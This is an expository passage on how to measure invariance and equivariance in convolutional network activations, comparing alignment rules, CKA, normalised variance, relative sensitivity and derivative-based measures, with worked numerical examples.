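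Zhang also measured the effect inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, using the cosine distance between aligned feature maps at every possible shift. Before the first subsampling step, the distance was zero for all shifts. After that step it was zero only for shifts that were multiples of two, and each further step doubled that number. Blurring clearly reduced the distances throughout. Networks trained without shifted images gave two random shifts of the same image the same class 88.1% of the time without blurring and 96.3% of the time with a five-entry blur.

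Blurring only partly solves the problem, because nonlinear steps can bring back the fine detail it removed. In an example from Azulay and Weiss, a blurred spike becomes 0, 4, 4, 0 after subsampling, while its shifted copy becomes 1, 6, 1, 0. Both add up to 8, as the theory requires. But if the next step lets through only values above 5, it removes the first signal entirely and leaves the 6 from the second. When Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's blurred networks on photographs shrunk to an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift still changed the predicted class in about 15% of cases.

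### Where exact shift equivariance stands now

*Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks* (Chaman and Dokmanić, 2020) replaces the fixed choice of entries with one that depends on their values. Adaptive polyphase sampling (APS) chooses the set of entries with the most energy. For the maxima 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, the two sets are 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, 1, 1, 1, and APS picks the second whether or not the signal has shifted. Networks with APS keep the same prediction under every shift that the guarantee covers, even before training.

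Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak (2026), in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, go a step further with Gaussian-Hermite sampling (GHS). GHS finds the largest entry in a feature map and describes the rest of the map relative to it, so the output stays in the same place wherever the feature was. They compared the methods on one shifted test image and on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18:

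| Downsampling method | Difference in output for one image | Predictions unchanged by shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Max pooling (standard network) | 2.77 | 90.9% |
| Blurring before subsampling | 0.70 | 98.1% |
| APS | 0.48 | 100% |
| GHS | 0.00 | 100% |

The middle column compares outputs without alignment, so some or all of the 0.48 for APS may come from features moving, which is not a fault in an equivariant layer. With GHS, the features don't move, so shifting them back would create a false response. The right alignment therefore depends on the architecture as well as the transformation.

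These guarantees apply to circular shifts by whole pixels. A camera movement brings in new content and rarely shifts the image by a whole number of pixels. The design in *Alias-Free ViT* handles half-pixel shifts much better than APS, but training it took 487 hours, compared with 98 for the APS version and 69 for the unmodified model. Most networks in use have no such protection against shifts.

For an ordinary pretrained network, shifts by multiples of the total stride are a sensible starting point because subsampling cannot disturb them. Any difference that remains after alignment then comes from the borders or a mistake in the procedure. Smaller shifts add aliasing, which, unlike a black border, is a real response of the network because the later layers receive the altered values.

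### Assuming how the features move

The expected movement of activations is easy to state for shifts but harder for rotations. If one channel responds to vertical edges and another to horizontal ones, a quarter turn of the input moves the response to a vertical edge into the other channel. Restoring the original activations then requires swapping the channels as well as rotating each feature map back. When the movement is unknown, researchers have assumed a rule for it, fitted one to data, or used a measure that doesn't need one.

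Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, assume a rule. Let $T_t$ be a transformation of strength $t$, such as a rotation by $t$ degrees, and let $T'_t$ be the assumed change in the output of a function $f$. The Lie derivative is

$$\mathcal{L}f(x) = \frac{d}{dt}\, T_t'^{-1}\big(f(T_t(x))\big)\Big|_{t=0}.$$

The derivative measures how fast the result moves away from $f(x)$ when the input is transformed very slightly and the expected change in the output is undone. For an equivariant function, undoing the change always gives back $f(x)$, so the derivative is zero. The local equivariance error is the squared length of this derivative divided by the number of outputs, averaged over images.

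The derivative also splits a network's error into a sum of contributions from its layers. Each contribution is the layer's own error multiplied by how much the later layers amplify or dampen it. Gruver and colleagues applied this to trained networks using 100 ImageNet images and found that much of the error in convolutional networks came from downsampling and from nonlinear steps such as ReLU. ReLU puts sharp corners into smooth signals, which creates detail too fine for the pixel grid, and tests with whole-pixel shifts do not detect the resulting error.

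Their assumption is reasonable for the output of a classifier, which shouldn't change at all when the image rotates slightly. It is much riskier for hidden layers. Schlesinger and colleagues tested a normalised version of the Lie derivative error on networks that process point clouds (sets of points in space). One network was equivariant to rotation by construction, in a way that also mixes its channels. The others were ordinary fully connected networks:

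| Network | Lie derivative error | CKA error |
|---|---|---|
| Equivariant by construction | 0.9999 | 0.0000 |
| Trained with rotated examples | 0.3702 | 0.0087 |
| Trained without rotated examples | 0.6413 | 0.0425 |
| Untrained | 0.2518 | 0.4601 |

The Lie derivative error ranks the provably equivariant network last and the untrained one first. The untrained network does well because its output hardly depends on the input, so rotating the input changes the output very little. The CKA error, which assumes no particular rule, puts all four networks in a sensible order.

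### Fitting the movement from data

Lenc and Vedaldi estimated the rule instead. They looked for a matrix $A$ and a vector $b$ such that

$$a_l(T(x)) \approx A\,a_l(x) + b$$

for all images, with the same $A$ and $b$ each time. An unrestricted matrix has far too many entries to learn. In a trial with hand-designed edge features on a grid of only 5 by 5 cells, it had about a million, and ordinary least squares on 1,000 images overfitted badly. They therefore let each predicted feature depend only on a few features near the position it should have come from. For convolutional networks, this becomes an extra layer that moves every entry to its expected position and then applies a bank of small filters, which can mix channels.

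They inserted such layers into AlexNet and trained them to restore correct classifications of transformed images. Turning the images upside down raised the network's error rate from 43% to 75%. A fitted layer after the first convolution brought it back to 43%, and one after the fifth brought it to 51%. For quarter turns, the corresponding error rates were 44% and 53%. A simple linear map could therefore almost completely undo the change in the early features, even though that change had greatly increased the network's errors.

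The fitted maps also showed which channels were approximately invariant, because the best predictor of such a channel's values after the transformation is its own values before it. For left–right mirroring, the share of invariant channels rose from 54% in the first convolutional layer to almost 100% in the fifth. For upside-down images, it fell from 55% to 18%. This fits the training data, since animals and objects in photographs often face either way but are seldom upside down.

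A fitted map can classify well without closely reproducing the original activations. From the third layer on, maps trained on class labels gave fewer classification errors than maps trained to match the activations, but matched the activations less closely. Fitting a linear map also assumes that the features transform linearly. Schlesinger and colleagues constructed features, some of them squared, that transform in a perfectly predictable but non-linear way. The best linear fits left errors of around 0.7, which could easily be mistaken for a lack of equivariance.

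### Measuring equivariance without a rule

Schlesinger and colleagues check whether a consistent relation could exist, without identifying it. If a layer is equivariant and $T'$ is invertible, the activations for an image determine those for its transformed copy, and vice versa. Information theory can test this when the activations take a limited number of distinct values.

Let $A$ be a layer's output for a randomly chosen image and $B$ its output for the transformed copy. The entropy $H(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a)$ measures the uncertainty about $A$, and $H(A|B)$ is the uncertainty that remains once $B$ is known. The difference, $I(A;B) = H(A) - H(A|B)$, is the mutual information. Normalised mutual information puts it on a scale from 0 to 1:

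$$\mathrm{NMI}(A,B) = \frac{2\,I(A;B)}{H(A)+H(B)}.$$

The score equals 1 exactly when each output determines the other, so a score below 1 rules out equivariance. The paper calls this test MIME (mutual information measure of equivariance).

The test used all 65,536 possible black-and-white images of 4 by 4 pixels. Each image went through two standard filters, the Laplacian, which compares each pixel with its neighbours on all sides, and the horizontal Sobel filter, which compares left with right. Each output was then reduced to two levels per pixel, and the values in each quadrant were added up.

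| Rotation | NMI, Sobel | NMI, Laplacian |
|---|---|---|
| 90° | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |
| 180° | 1.0000 | 1.0000 |
| 270° | 0.1954 | 1.0000 |

The Laplacian treats all four directions alike, so its output rotates with the image. A quarter turn changes left–right differences into up–down ones, which the Sobel filter doesn't measure, so most of the information is lost. A half turn swaps left and right, so the Sobel output rotates and changes sign. If the aligned values are $r$ and $-r$, the max difference is $2|r|$, but NMI stays high because one value determines the other.

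Quadrant sums reduce the number of distinct outputs. This matters because when nearly every image has its own output, any pairing of images looks perfectly informative. With no filter, randomly shuffled pairs of raw images had the same mutual information as the true pairs, 16 bits. The full Laplacian output had 45,707 distinct values, and shuffled pairs still had 14.4 bits. With quadrant sums there were 486 distinct values, and the true pairs had 7.3 bits, compared with 0.8 for shuffled pairs. The problem is far worse for real activations, which are continuous and high-dimensional.

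For real layers the paper uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), in a test called CKALE. CKA compares the relations between images. Take the activations of $n$ images, subtract each feature's average, and let $K_{ij}$ be the dot product of the activations for images $i$ and $j$. Do the same for the transformed copies to get $K'_{ij}$. With these dot products, known as a linear kernel, CKA is

$$\mathrm{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}K'_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}'^2}}.$$

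CKA ranges from 0 to 1 and equals 1 when the two tables of dot products are proportional. The CKA error in the earlier table is 1 minus CKA. Swapping two channels doesn't change CKA because it leaves every dot product the same. The same is true of any other orthogonal transformation, meaning a rotation, reflection or reordering of the features that preserves lengths and angles.

CKA can fall when the geometry of the features changes, even if no information is lost. Suppose a single feature has the values 1, 2 and 3 for three images, and 1, 3 and 2 for their transformed copies. Each value determines its partner, so NMI is 1, but CKA is 0.25. A CKA below 1 therefore rules out equivariance only if $T'$ is orthogonal. For the squared features that the linear fits failed to match, CKA was 0.74, well above the 0.007 of a filter that wasn't equivariant, but well below 1.

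### Why a perfect score is not proof

Equivariance guarantees an NMI of 1, and a CKA of 1 if $T'$ is orthogonal, but a score of 1 doesn't guarantee equivariance in any useful sense, because many different relations produce it. For example, if a layer assigned every possible image its own random code number, the code of an image would determine the code of its rotated copy. NMI would then be 1, even though the only rule connecting the codes would be a lookup table. As noted earlier, equivariance means little if $T'$ can be any function.

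CKA is stricter, but it would also be 1 for a layer whose features moved left whenever the image moved right, or didn't move at all. A score of 1 therefore doesn't show whether the layer is equivariant or invariant, or whether its features moved as expected. The score applies only to the images and rotations tested.

A nearly perfect CKA can hide aliasing too. Schlesinger and colleagues rotated images by about 115 degrees and passed them through a network whose correct $T'$ they knew. Subsampling the feature maps raised the true equivariance error from 0.134 to 0.217, and blurring them before subsampling reduced it to 0.153. CKA stayed at about 0.999 in all three cases. Shuffled pairs scored about 0.07, so the high values weren't due to chance. Interpolation and subsampling change every feature a little but leave the similarities between images almost intact.

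CKA is therefore better for finding layers where a simple relation clearly fails than for confirming that one holds. It also gives a single number for a whole set of images, so it can't show how much the features of one image changed or at which position. The max and mean differences can, but they require a specific alignment rule, either assumed or fitted.

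## Choosing a difference function: maximum, mean and normalised measures

After alignment, the paired activations are two arrays of the same shape, often with millions of entries. A difference function reduces them to one number, and two reasonable functions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same pair.

### Six measures on the same 100 entries

In the formulas below, $a_i$ is the $i$th of $n$ entries in the activation tensor for the original input, $b_i$ is the matching entry for the transformed input, and $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are the averages over all $n$ entries.

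| Measure | Formula | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Max difference | $\max_i \lvert b_i-a_i\rvert$ | How large is the biggest change in any entry? |
| Mean difference | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \lvert b_i-a_i\rvert$ | How much does an entry change on average? |
| Signed mean | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (b_i-a_i)$ | Did the activations rise or fall overall? |
| Euclidean distance | $\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-a_i)^2}$ | How far did the whole tensor move? |
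| Cosine distance | $1-\dfrac{\sum_i a_i b_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i a_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i b_i^2}}$ | How much did the pattern change, ignoring its overall strength? |
| Correlation | $\dfrac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$ | How similar are the patterns, ignoring strength and average level? |

Correlation is a similarity, so 1 means that the pattern is unchanged. The other five are 0 when nothing changes.

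Suppose a layer has 100 entries, of which 50 equal 1 and 50 equal 3. Transformation A raises one of the 1s to 6 and leaves the other 99 entries unchanged. Transformation B raises every entry by 0.5. Transformation C raises half of the 1s and half of the 3s by 0.5 and lowers the rest by 0.5.

| Measure | A: one entry by 5 | B: all up by 0.5 | C: half up, half down by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max difference | 5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
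| Mean difference | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Signed mean | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Euclidean distance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Cosine distance | 0.024 | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| Correlation | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

A causes ten times the response of B when measured by the max difference, but only a tenth of B's response when measured by the mean difference. The Euclidean distance is the same for both, because $\sqrt{5^2} = \sqrt{100 \times 0.5^2} = 5$.

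The signed mean is zero for C because 50 increases cancel 50 decreases, even though every entry changed. It therefore can't be used alone to test whether a layer responded, but it is useful alongside the mean difference. In the earlier example of a single edge in a row of seven entries, the mean difference without alignment was larger when the edge moved than when it vanished. The signed mean distinguishes the two cases because it is 0 for the edge that moved and −1/7 for the edge that vanished.

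Dividing the maximum difference by the mean difference shows how concentrated a response is. This ratio is 100 for A and 1 for B and C. It ranges from 1, when all entries change equally, to $n$, when only one entry changes.

### Maximum or mean

The maximum difference is better for detecting a response concentrated in a few entries, such as one channel reacting to a small covered patch. The mean difference is better for a widespread response, such as the response to a slight dimming of the whole image. Each measure has a weakness that gets worse in large tensors.

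The max difference depends on a single entry, so one outlier, such as an entry next to a padded border, can determine it. It also tends to grow with the size of the tensor, since adding entries can raise the maximum but never lower it. If every entry changes by independent random noise with a standard deviation of 1, the max difference is typically about 2.7 for 100 entries and about 5.2 for the 3.2 million entries of the first-layer tensor described earlier. The mean difference is about 0.8 in both cases. The Euclidean distance grows much faster, from about 10 to about 1,800, but dividing it by $\sqrt{n}$ removes this growth.

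The mean difference has the opposite problem, because it dilutes a local response. If one entry of that large tensor changes by 5, the mean difference is 0.0000016. If a block of 10 by 10 entries in one channel changes by 1, the mean difference is only 0.00003. Averaging within each channel raises the affected channel's mean difference to 0.002. After ReLU, many entries are zero for both images, which dilutes the average further.

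Averaging the largest 1% of changes is a useful compromise. In the large tensor, this average covers about 32,000 entries, so no single outlier can dominate it, and it excludes the millions of unchanged entries.

### Why raw values don't compare between layers

The scale of a layer's activations is partly arbitrary. If a convolutional layer is followed by ReLU, we can multiply its weights and biases by 10 and divide the next layer's weights by 10 without changing the network's output for any image. ReLU passes on positive numbers unchanged, so its output is ten times larger, and the next layer cancels the factor. But the max difference, mean difference and Euclidean distance at the rescaled layer are also ten times larger, so we can't use the raw values to tell which of two layers the transformation disturbed more.

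Trained networks do have such differences in scale. Quiroga and colleagues measured how much activations varied across rotated, scaled and shifted copies of images in a small network. The raw variance was much lower in the convolutional layers than in the fully connected ones, which generally had larger activations, so ranking layers by raw variance would mostly have ranked them by scale. The variance was also much lower for MNIST digits than for CIFAR-10 photographs, which have less uniform backgrounds.

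Pooling also shrinks the feature maps, so a deep layer may have far fewer entries than an early one. The max difference and Euclidean distance change with the number of entries, even when the scale of the activations stays the same. Comparing layers fairly requires dividing the difference by a quantity that scales with the layer's ordinary activity.

### Dividing by the variation between images

One such denominator comes from the layer's response to different images. Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009) introduced an early version based on firing rates in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*. They counted a unit as firing when its response passed a threshold, which they set so that the unit fired for 1% of random inputs. They chose inputs that activated the unit almost maximally, transformed them, and measured how often it still fired. The invariance score is this local firing rate divided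 by the global rate of 1%.

A unit that keeps firing for 40% of the transformed inputs scores 40, and the highest possible score at that threshold is 100. The denominator gives a score of 1 to a unit that fires for everything, which would otherwise look perfectly invariant. For one set of tests, Goodfellow and colleagues used video filmed at 60 frames per second and treated the five frames before and after each chosen frame as its transformed copies. This let them test rotation in three dimensions without simulating it.

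Firing rates miss changes that don't cross the threshold, so Quiroga and colleagues replaced them with variances. For one activation $a$, they take $n$ images $x_i$ and $m$ transformations $t_j$, and record $a(t_j(x_i))$ for every combination. The normalised variance is

$$\mathrm{NV}(a) = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathrm{Var}_j\big[a(t_j(x_i))\big]}{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathrm{Var}_i\big[a(t_j(x_i))\big]}.$$

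The numerator is the variance across transformations of the same image, averaged over images. The denominator is the variance across images under the same transformation, averaged over transformations. A small example has three images and three rotations:

| | 0° | 10° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Image 2 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Image 3 | 10 | 11 | 12 |

Each row has a variance of 1 and each column a variance of 16, so the normalised variance is 1/16, or about 0.06. Multiplying every activation by 10 multiplies both variances by 100 and leaves the ratio unchanged.

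A value of 0 means that the activation is exactly invariant to these transformations on these images. A value below 1 means that transforming an image changes the activation less than swapping it for another image does, and a value above 1 means that it changes the activation more. Values between 0 and 1 have only this relative meaning, and Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that no theory establishes how low the ratio must be for an activation to count as approximately invariant.

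Estimating the measure takes little computation. Results from 24 images and 24 transformations were within 10.6% of those from 2,304 of each, and results from 385 of each were within 1.5%.

#### Small denominators and moving features

The ratio becomes unstable when an activation hardly varies between images. In a set of centred digits on black backgrounds, the entries at the border of a feature map always receive black pixels. Their variance between images is almost zero until a shift moves part of a digit into the border, and the ratio can then be very large. If both variances are zero, the activation never changes, and Quiroga and colleagues set the ratio to 1 by convention.

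For a whole feature map, the normalised measure averages the numerators (variances across transformations) and the denominators (variances across images) over all positions before dividing. Suppose an interior position has variances of 1 across transformations and 4 across images, and a border position has 0.01 and 0.001. The separate ratios are 0.25 and 10, which average to about 5.1. Averaging first gives 0.505 divided by 2.0005, or about 0.25, so the nearly inactive border no longer dominates.

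Normalised variance compares the same entry under every transformation, so it measures invariance. Filling the table with aligned activations instead would test equivariance.

Variance also works best when activations cluster around one value, but an activation that responds only to certain classes may have two clusters. Quiroga and colleagues offer a second version that replaces each variance with the average distance between pairs of activations. The distance can be any suitable function, including one that compares whole feature maps. If the distance is the squared difference, the average is twice the variance, so this version gives almost the same ratio as before.

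#### How well the ratio works

A good measure should show more invariance in a network after training on transformed images. Quiroga and colleagues trained networks on increasingly varied transformations and found that normalised variance fell as expected, mainly in the fully connected layers. The firing-rate score often indicated less invariance instead.

However, that result is weak evidence about the original score. Quiroga and colleagues' formula for that score computes the local firing rate as an average over the whole dataset instead of over inputs that strongly activate the unit. With this formula, a unit that fires for 1% of all transformed images scores about 1 whether it fires for every copy of a few images or for scattered copies of many, so the score can't detect invariance.

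Analysis of variance, a standard significance test for differences between group averages, rejected invariance for almost every activation. A trained network is seldom exactly invariant, and with enough data a significance test detects even negligible differences, whereas the aim here is to measure the size of the response.

The denominator also helps distinguish invariance from general insensitivity, which gave an untrained network the best Lie derivative error. *In What Ways Are Deep Neural Networks Invariant* (Kvinge, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) measured rotation invariance in the features just before the classifier, dividing by the average distance between different images, and in the softmax output, without such a denominator. Untrained networks looked far more invariant than trained ones at the softmax output, but much less invariant in the features. The two measurements come from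 different layers, so the denominator may not explain the whole reversal.

Even after normalisation, the choice of distance can change which networks appear more invariant. Kvinge and colleagues compared ordinary convolutional networks with networks designed to be equivariant to 45-degree rotations. They trained ten of each on rotated digits, and all exceeded 98% accuracy. The equivariant networks' features were more invariant than the ordinary networks' by normalised Euclidean distance, but less invariant by normalised cosine similarity. They were also more invariant by cosine similarity without normalisation. Kvinge and colleagues suggest that the equivariant networks may keep rotated copies closer together, while the ordinary ones spread different images further apart.

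The distance and the denominator can therefore each change which network looks more invariant. So can the choice of images, since a set containing only cats varies less than a mixed one, which alone would raise the ratio. A ranking is more convincing if it holds under two distances. SimCLR is a training method that rewards similar features for an image and its altered copies. In another experiment by Kvinge and colleagues, a network trained this way was the most invariant to mirroring by both Euclidean distance and cosine similarity.

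### Dividing by the response to random noise

A small internal response may only mean that the transformation barely changed the pixels, as when a photograph of a clear sky is shifted by one pixel. In *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*, Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) controlled for this by comparing the response with the response to random noise that changed the pixels by the same amount.

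Their transformations $\tau$ were diffeomorphisms, smooth deformations that stretch an image like a rubber sheet without tearing it. The pixels moved by a distance of about one pixel. They measured the average distance between each image and its deformed copy, then generated noise $\eta$ of exactly that length in a random direction. The relative sensitivity of a function $f$, which can be the network's output or an internal layer, is

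$$R_f = \frac{\langle \lVert f(\tau x)-f(x)\rVert^2 \rangle}{\langle \lVert f(x+\eta)-f(x)\rVert^2 \rangle},$$

where the angle brackets denote a mean or median over images and random changes. If the deformation moves the activations by a distance of 2 and equally large noise moves them by 20, the ratio is 4/400, or 0.01. A ratio of 1 means that the deformation has no more and no less effect than noise. Petrini and colleagues mainly reported medians, which reflect a typical image better than a mean that a few extreme images can dominate.

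Before training, the ratio for the output was about 1 in every architecture tested. After training, it was usually between 0.01 and 0.1 for modern convolutional networks. It rose in a fully connected network. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, it fell below 1 on only one dataset, to about 0.6. The networks that ended with low ratios had therefore learned a tolerance specific to deformation.

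The ratio was also closely related to test error. Across 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10, the logarithms of the two had a correlation of 0.97. The error was roughly $0.2\sqrt{R_f}$, so a ratio of 0.01 went with an error of about 2%. The architectures differed in many other ways, so this correlation doesn't prove that lowering the ratio would reduce a network's error.

Petrini and colleagues divide a network's response to deformation by the variation between images to get $D_f$, a measure much like normalised variance. They divide the response to noise by the same variation to get $G_f$. The variation cancels in the ratio $R_f = D_f/G_f$, which was far more closely related to accuracy than $D_f$ was. The more accurate networks tended to be more sensitive to noise, so a low $R_f$ can come from a strong response to noise as well as from a weak response to deformation.

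Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2022), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, applied the same measures to internal layers. The ratio fell from layer to layer in VGG networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. To explain the trend, they analysed simple networks that judge the distance between two bright pixels. In these networks, $G_k$ grows in proportion to $A_k$, the effective size of the receptive field at layer $k$. $D_k$ shrinks as $1/A_k^2$ in networks without strides and as $1/A_k$ in networks with them.

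Doubling the receptive field in a network without strides therefore divides the ratio by eight. A factor of four comes from greater tolerance to deformation and a factor of two from greater sensitivity to noise. The noise builds up because ReLU removes its negative values, which would otherwise largely cancel the positive ones when later layers average them. The numerator and denominator are both worth reporting because the ratio alone does not separate the effect of deformation from that of noise.

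Random noise is also a change that rarely occurs in photographs. A shift of several pixels can greatly change the pixel values of a detailed image, and noise that changes them by the same amount may make the image unrecognisable. The ratio would then be low partly because the noise had destroyed the content.

### Cosine distance and correlation

Cosine distance doesn't depend on the overall scale of the activations, and researchers often use it to compare feature maps, as Zhang did in the experiment on subsampling. In *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023) argue that cosine distance is misleading for comparing layers because it depends on the mean activation.

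Under cosine similarity, a layer with a high average activation can look almost invariant even when its patterns before and after the transformation are unrelated. For example, the feature maps (0, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 1, 1) have a cosine similarity of 0.5 and a correlation of 0. Adding 10 to every entry of both maps changes neither pattern, so the correlation stays at 0, but the cosine similarity rises to 441/442, or about 0.998, because both maps now consist mostly of the same constant.

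Bruintjes and colleagues checked this in a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10. They rotated images by 90 degrees and computed an invariance score after each residual block. Scores based on cosine similarity had a correlation of 0.63 with the size of the activations, compared with 0.11 for scores based on Pearson correlation (the standard form in the table above). These figures come from a single network with about 20 blocks and may not carry over to others, but the arithmetic behind the argument holds for any network. The influence of activation size makes Zhang's nonzero cosine distances harder to compare between layers. Zhang's finding that the distance was zero before the first subsampling step still stands, since a distance of zero means that the patterns match whatever their average.

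Correlation can also miss changes. It is 1 for transformation B above, even though B changed every entry. Correlation and cosine similarity are both 1 whenever a transformation multiplies all the activations by the same positive number. For example, halving every pixel value in the toy network halves the activations after ReLU, so both measures are 1, but the confidence falls from 0.88 to 0.50. Correlation is also undefined when a feature map is constant, for example when ReLU sets an entire channel to zero.

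*Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Motyka, 2022), the thesis behind the Delft paper, replaces negative correlations with zero so that scores run from 0 to 1. This hides some predictable changes. For example, a half turn flips the sign of the Sobel filter's output, which gives a correlation of −1. The score is then 0, the same as for two unrelated maps.

To allow for features that move between channels, Bruintjes and colleagues compare each transformed channel with every original channel and keep the highest correlation. This handles the earlier case of vertical and horizontal edges exchanging places, but a high correlation can also arise by chance. If a layer had 256 channels of random noise, each 4 by 4, the best match for a channel would typically have a correlation of about 0.65. Repeating the calculation with activations from two unrelated images gives a baseline.

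Motyka also notes that this equivariance test needs a transformation that applies to both images and feature maps, which rules out colour changes. Correlation can still measure invariance to colour, because the features stay in the same places.

### Derivatives and finite differences

All these measures are finite differences, because they compare an image with a copy that differs by a definite amount. A derivative instead measures how fast the activations change as the image begins to change. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (2026), in *Beyond Activation Alignment*, use derivatives to describe which small input changes a representation amplifies and which it suppresses.

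Let $f(x)$ be a layer's activations and let $J(x)$ be the Jacobian, the matrix containing the derivative of every activation with respect to every pixel. For a small change of size $\epsilon$ in a direction $v$,

$$\lVert f(x+\epsilon v)-f(x)\rVert^2 = \epsilon^2\, v^\top M(x)\, v + o(\epsilon^2), \qquad M(x)=J(x)^\top J(x).$$

The left side is the squared Euclidean distance between paired activations. The first term on the right approximates this distance using the derivative, and $o(\epsilon^2)$ is an error that becomes negligible compared with $\epsilon^2$ as the change shrinks. The matrix $M(x)$, called the pullback metric, therefore gives the response to any small change.

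For example, suppose a layer has two activations, $3u$ and $v$, where $u$ and $v$ are now the values of two pixels. The diagonal entries of $M$ are 9 and 1, and its other entries are 0. Changing the first pixel by 0.1 moves the activations by 0.3, and changing the second by 0.1 moves them by 0.1.

Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani average such matrices over many images and split the result into gain and shape. Gain is the average of the diagonal entries, here 5, and measures total sensitivity. Shape is the matrix divided by the sum of its diagonal entries, here 0.9 and 0.1, and shows how sensitivity is spread over directions. Multiplying both activations by 10 raises the gain to 500 and does not change the shape.

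Removing the gain makes layers of different scale comparable, but it also discards scale information that can be informative. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani tested whether their measure could match corresponding layers in separately trained small networks. In their best setting, it was right 93.8% of the time with gain included and 78.1% with shape alone. Centered kernel alignment reached 94.4%.

A derivative can be a poor predictor of the response to a larger change. Take an activation equal to $\max(0, x-1)$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel. At a brightness of 0.9 its derivative is zero, but raising the brightness by 0.5 changes the activation from 0 to 0.4. The derivative can also be large when the final difference is zero. If an object looks the same after a half turn, the activations may change quickly as it starts to rotate but return to their original values by the end of the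 turn. Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani say their method doesn't capture strongly nonlinear responses to finite changes.

Derivatives are also hard to use for some image transformations. An image can't be slightly mirrored, so mirroring has no derivative. An image can be shifted by a tiny fraction of a pixel, but the resulting pixel values depend on the interpolation method. Petrini and colleagues found that the choice of method affected their ratio when the displacement was much smaller than a pixel, so they used displacements of about one pixel.

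Whole-pixel shifts miss the aliasing that the Lie derivative detects, but according to Gruver and colleagues, fractional shifts also detect it. Finite differences are therefore enough to detect aliasing if the shift is well chosen.

Measuring the response at several strengths shows whether a derivative describes it adequately. If the Euclidean distance doubles when a rotation goes from 1 to 2 degrees, and doubles again at 4 degrees, the response is close to linear over that range. If the distance jumps or levels off, only a measurement at the strength of interest is reliable.

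### Matching the measure to the purpose

| Purpose | Measure | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Find a strong response in a few entries | Max difference | Check the average of the largest 1% of changes in case of an outlier |
| Find a weak response across a whole layer | Mean difference | Compute it for each channel too, so that local responses don't disappear |
| See whether activations rose or fell | Signed mean | Report the mean difference beside it, since increases and decreases cancel |
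| Measure total movement within one layer | Euclidean distance | Divide by $\sqrt{n}$ if the image size varies |
| Compare patterns in layers with different average activations | Correlation | Report changes in strength and average level separately |
| Compare invariance between layers | Normalised variance | Use the same images throughout and watch for denominators near zero |
| Test for tolerance to one kind of change in particular | Response divided by the response to equally large noise | Report both responses as well as the ratio |
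| Describe sensitivity to very small changes | Derivative | Repeat the measurement at realistic strengths |

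## Choosing a layer and seeing how the finding changes

After ReLU, the toy network responds just as strongly when the bar moves left as when it moves right. After pooling, it responds only when the bar moves right. Two people who each recorded a different one of these layers would reach different conclusions about the same network and images, even if both measured correctly.

### The comparison with a medical scan

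The choice of layer decides which responses an experimenter can find, just as scans of the knee and chest show different things about the same patient. Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) made a similar comparison when it described a method that labels neurons in an image classifier with pictures of what activates them, such as a floppy ear, as "almost a kind of MRI for neural networks". That remark was about making neurons understandable, and it is applied to the choice of layer here only as an illustration.

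Functional MRI (fMRI), which maps brain activity, is a closer parallel because it contrasts two conditions. A volunteer alternates between blocks of doing a task and blocks of not doing it, and researchers look for places in the brain where the signal rises and falls with the blocks. Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023) applied this design to a small language model, Galactica-125M, in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*. They alternated ten prompts on one subject, such as palaeontology, with eleven on other subjects, and recorded 259,744 internal values for each piece of text the model produced. They counted a value as active if it clearly differed between the two kinds of prompt.

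They repeated this in five runs with new prompts. For each subject, they collected the values that were active in at least three of four runs, then checked which collection was most active in the fifth run. This correctly identified all five academic subjects.

Comparing an image with its transformed copy is the same kind of contrast, with the original image as the "off" condition. It needs less averaging because the two images differ only in the transformation, while prompts on different subjects differ in almost every word.

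The analogy fails in two important ways. An fMRI scanner measures blood oxygen, which follows neural activity indirectly and with a delay, and each point in the scan covers thousands of neurons. In an artificial network, each recorded activation is the exact number that the next layer receives, so the recordings have neither problem, as Nencka and colleagues note.

Layers also differ from body parts such as the knee and chest in that they process one another's output. Brain regions do too, but with many loops. In a plain network without skip connections, the response at layer 8 comes entirely from the response at layer 7. A large response at layer 8 therefore doesn't show that layer 8 caused it, since the change may have begun at layer 2. The responses at successive layers trace a single change through the network, so they are much easier to interpret together than one at a time.

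### An early experiment with two layers

Zeiler and Fergus (2013) made one of the first comparisons of this kind in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using an eight-layer network they had trained on ImageNet. They shifted five images vertically, rescaled them and rotated them by varying amounts. For each copy, they measured the Euclidean distance between its activations and the original's in layer 1 and in layer 7, and the probability the network gave to the correct class.

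Even small transformations greatly changed the first layer's response. Layer 7's response changed less, and for shifts and changes of scale, its distance from the response to the original image grew roughly in proportion to the strength of the transformation. The network's output was stable under shifts and changes of scale, but rotation generally changed it, except for objects with rotational symmetry.

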